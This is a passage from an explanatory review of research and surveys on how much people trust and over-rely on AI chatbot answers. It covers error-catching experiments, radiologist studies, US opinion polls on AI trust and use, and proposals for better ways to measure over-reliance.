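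Overall, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At these rates, they would make 22 justified objections and 5 mistaken ones if 50 of 100 ratings were wrong, but about 2 justified objections and 9 or 10 mistaken ones if only 5 were wrong. People who find that their doubts are usually unfounded may stop acting on them, and then miss the few errors they would have caught.

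Practice with more frequent errors might help people catch errors in AI answers. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had workers on a medical labelling platform sort cell images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in practice images and told workers whether they had labelled those correctly. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous than when 20% were. An employer could similarly train staff on AI answers that include many known errors, but staff might then reject more correct answers.

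An AI that is wrong 5% of the time causes at most 5 errors per 100 questions, even if people notice none of them, which is far below the 40 in the first example. But people may ask a better AI more questions, and someone who asks 1,000 and accepts every answer ends up with 50 errors.

### What an error costs

A wrong answer cost participants five cents in the comparison of ChatGPT with Google's excerpts. When an error matters this little, accepting an answer without checking can be sensible. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the resulting loss is greater than the effort of checking. If a check takes two minutes and always finds the error, checking an AI that is wrong half the time saves time on average when an error would waste more than four minutes. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the error would have to waste more than 40 minutes.

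Low stakes in experiments may lead researchers to overestimate how often people accept medical advice without checking it, while high error rates may lead them to underestimate it. Nobody can tell from the experiments alone which effect is larger.

People are not always cautious when their decisions have real consequences, either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed AI advice that contradicted clear evidence, despite negative consequences for themselves and others.

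### Who takes part

Most participants have no special knowledge of the task, which was the case in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Professionals may do better, but they also accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

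These figures may not apply to a hospital. The first ten suggestions were all correct so that the system would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A radiologist who had used a real system for a year would know more about its weaknesses.

Experimenters also give AI advice to people who would never ask for it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half of all respondents and roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over said they never used chatbots. Majorities of the non-users cited lack of interest, privacy and possible inaccuracies as reasons.

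People who use AI trust it much more than those who don't. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a US research organisation, describes a November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults. When asked "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?", 5% answered "a lot" and 45% "some". The share who gave either answer was 80% among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 73% among weekly users, 56% among occasional users and 20% among people who never used it. Leaving out the last group raises the overall share from 50% to about 68%. An experiment on a cross-section of the public may therefore underestimate how much a chatbot's users trust it.

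### Whether use has grown faster than trust

Surveys consistently show that AI use is growing, but their findings on trust differ. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by telephone in March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. It asked how much of the time they thought they "can trust the information generated by AI". Three percent said "almost all of the time", 18% "most of the time", 49% "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". The first two answers together made up 21%, compared with 22% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had used AI for "researching topics you are curious about" rose from 37% to 51%.

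AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* found a rise in trust. The polling centre, run by the Associated Press and NORC, asked 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026 how confident they were that information from AI, chatbots or search results "is reliable and factual". Nine percent were extremely or very confident and 41% were somewhat confident, up from 5% and 30% in 2024. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 4.1 points.

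| Survey | Use | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 to March 2026 | Have used AI for research: 37% to 51% | Can trust AI most or almost all of the time: 22% to 21% |
| AP-NORC, 2024 to 2026 | Get information about the government from a chatbot daily: 6% to 11% | At least somewhat confident in AI information: 35% to 50% |
| NORC, April to November 2025 | Never use AI in personal life: 51% to 38% | Asked only in November: 50% trust it some or a lot |

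Use clearly grew faster than trust in the Quinnipiac polls but not in the AP-NORC polls, where the share of people who were at least somewhat confident rose by 15 points. AP-NORC also found that the share of Americans who thought chatbot results were always or often based on facts rose from 8% in 2024 (Fortune, 2024) to 16% by 2026.

The surveys' results may differ because of timing, since trust could have risen between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, before Quinnipiac first asked about it. The wording may also matter, because AP-NORC's question includes search results, which many people have trusted for years.

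An AP-NORC (2026) press release describes its usage figure as daily use of AI chatbots, but the question covered only their use for getting information about the government. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day might have answered "never". Only 7% trusted chatbots a great deal or quite a bit for information about the government, so general confidence in AI information is also a poor guide to trust on that subject.

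The figures do not show that anyone relied on AI they distrusted, although Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking". In 2026, 51% of respondents had used AI for research and 70% trusted it at least some of the time, so everyone who used it for research could have been among those who trusted it at least sometimes. Interviews, such as those with the students who depend on AI they doubt, provide better evidence of reliance without trust.

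If trust at each level of use had been the same in April 2025 as in NORC's November survey, the growth in use alone would have raised overall trust from about 43% to 50%. Quinnipiac found no such rise over a similar period. People who took up AI may have kept their doubts, or long-standing users may have become more sceptical. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but a single survey cannot show this.

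The trend in use is similar outside the United States. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI across six countries rose from 18% to 34% in a year. The University of Oxford reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of active users in that survey trusted AI-generated news.

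OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. This figure is evidence of use, but it does not measure whether those users believed the answers, acted on them or thought a chatbot should be giving them. It also counts people who ask for a birthday poem together with people who ask about medicines.

People interpreting surveys can also mistake perceived legitimacy for trust. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine proof that an AI tool was more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would then rely solely on the AI, while 14% would rely solely on a human and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, another computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw this as a lack of trust. But respondents were asked to assume that the AI was more accurate, so those who still wanted only a human may have thought that a machine should not make such decisions, and those who wanted both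 may have expected two readers to catch more.

### Reliance over weeks and months

Participants who answer eight questions in one sitting have little time to form a habit or discover that earlier advice was bad. Over months, people might learn which subjects a chatbot handles badly and rely on it less for those. They might also stop checking its answers because nothing has gone wrong yet, or lose the skill to check them. Repeated opinion polls cannot show which of these happens, because they compare population averages and do not track each person's behaviour.

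Research that follows the same people over time is at an early stage. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025) and related work by Phang and colleagues (2025) as signs of what they call a potential relationship between how much people use chatbots and how much they rely on them, for example for emotional support. Dependence is not the same as over-reliance, so a study that recorded only how dependent people felt after a month would not show whether they had become worse at spotting wrong answers. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of the participants regular access to a chatbot and measuring everyone's ability to spot errors at the start and end.

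Chat logs cover far more people than laboratory studies do, and they record questions those people chose to ask. Ibrahim and colleagues write that people increasingly trust language models with consequential decisions in healthcare, education and personal life, citing an analysis of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues (2025) among other work. Logs can show that people ask about these subjects, but people may ask without trusting the answers.

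Logs also don't show whether the user checked the answer elsewhere or acted on it. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer in 100 conversations, and 20 users object while the other 80 leave without comment. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports that 85% of respondents to a small survey said they dealt with AI errors by consulting external sources. If 85% of the silent users did this and found the error, 12 would still believe the answer. The Decoder reports that only 4% of people who get news from chatbots regularly click through to the original sources. If only 4% of the silent users checked and found the error, about 77 would still believe the answer. The log would be the same in both cases, though the two surveys asked different people about different things.

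Logs also rarely include what the user thought before asking, so researchers usually cannot calculate a switch fraction, RAIR or RSR from them. Researchers could fill some of these gaps by contacting users a week later, with their permission, to ask what they believed beforehand, whether they checked the output and what they did.

### Gaps in measuring over-reliance

In a position paper first published in September 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard measures are poorly suited to language models because conversations often have no single moment of decision, answers can be partly right, and people use the same chatbot for tasks with very different standards of success. They propose measuring reliance at several points and levels of detail, judging it by what happens to the user, and recording other behaviour, such as checking answers.

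Later studies support the first proposal. Zheng and colleagues' smart-lock experiment recorded reactions to each paragraph, which revealed errors that participants had left unchanged while asking for other corrections. The type of answer may also matter. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), the comparison of checking tools, participants judging lists or summaries were somewhat less accurate with either the matching paragraphs or the AI explanations than with the whole article, though the differences may be due to chance. Results from questions with one-line answers may therefore not apply to the long replies that chatbots often give.

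Continuous recording has been less successful so far. Liu and colleagues found some interaction patterns linked to over-reliance, but they present their work as a first step towards detecting over-reliance while people use a chatbot.

The proposal to record other behaviour also has support. The experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors, which looks like over-reliance, but they rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so failing to object to an error did not mean adopting it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, also lists scepticism, verification and reliance separately, and classifies the car-search experiment as measuring scepticism and reliance but not verification.

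Judging reliance by its outcome is harder to defend. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that relying on a chatbot could count as appropriate reliance if the user achieves the desired result, and as over-reliance if not. Under this definition, a man who follows a chatbot's sound advice to take an early train has over-relied if the train breaks down and he misses his interview, even if he would have missed it whatever he did. The definition of under-reliance excludes such unavoidable failures, because it requires that relying on the chatbot would have produced the desired result.

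Outcomes are more useful for comparing groups. Researchers could give a random half of a group of job seekers access to a chatbot and ask everyone six months later whether they had found work they liked. The difference between the two halves would show whether access helped on average, but not who had relied on the chatbot too much.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models is limited, and attribute this partly to the lack of good measures. They also used three language models to classify 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents. Over the past decade, reports involving over-reliance on AI of any kind grew in number and made up a sustained share of the total. But the database contains only cases that went wrong and that someone reported. Without knowing how often people accepted AI output and nothing went wrong, researchers cannot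 tell whether over-reliance has become more likely each time someone uses AI or people are using AI more.
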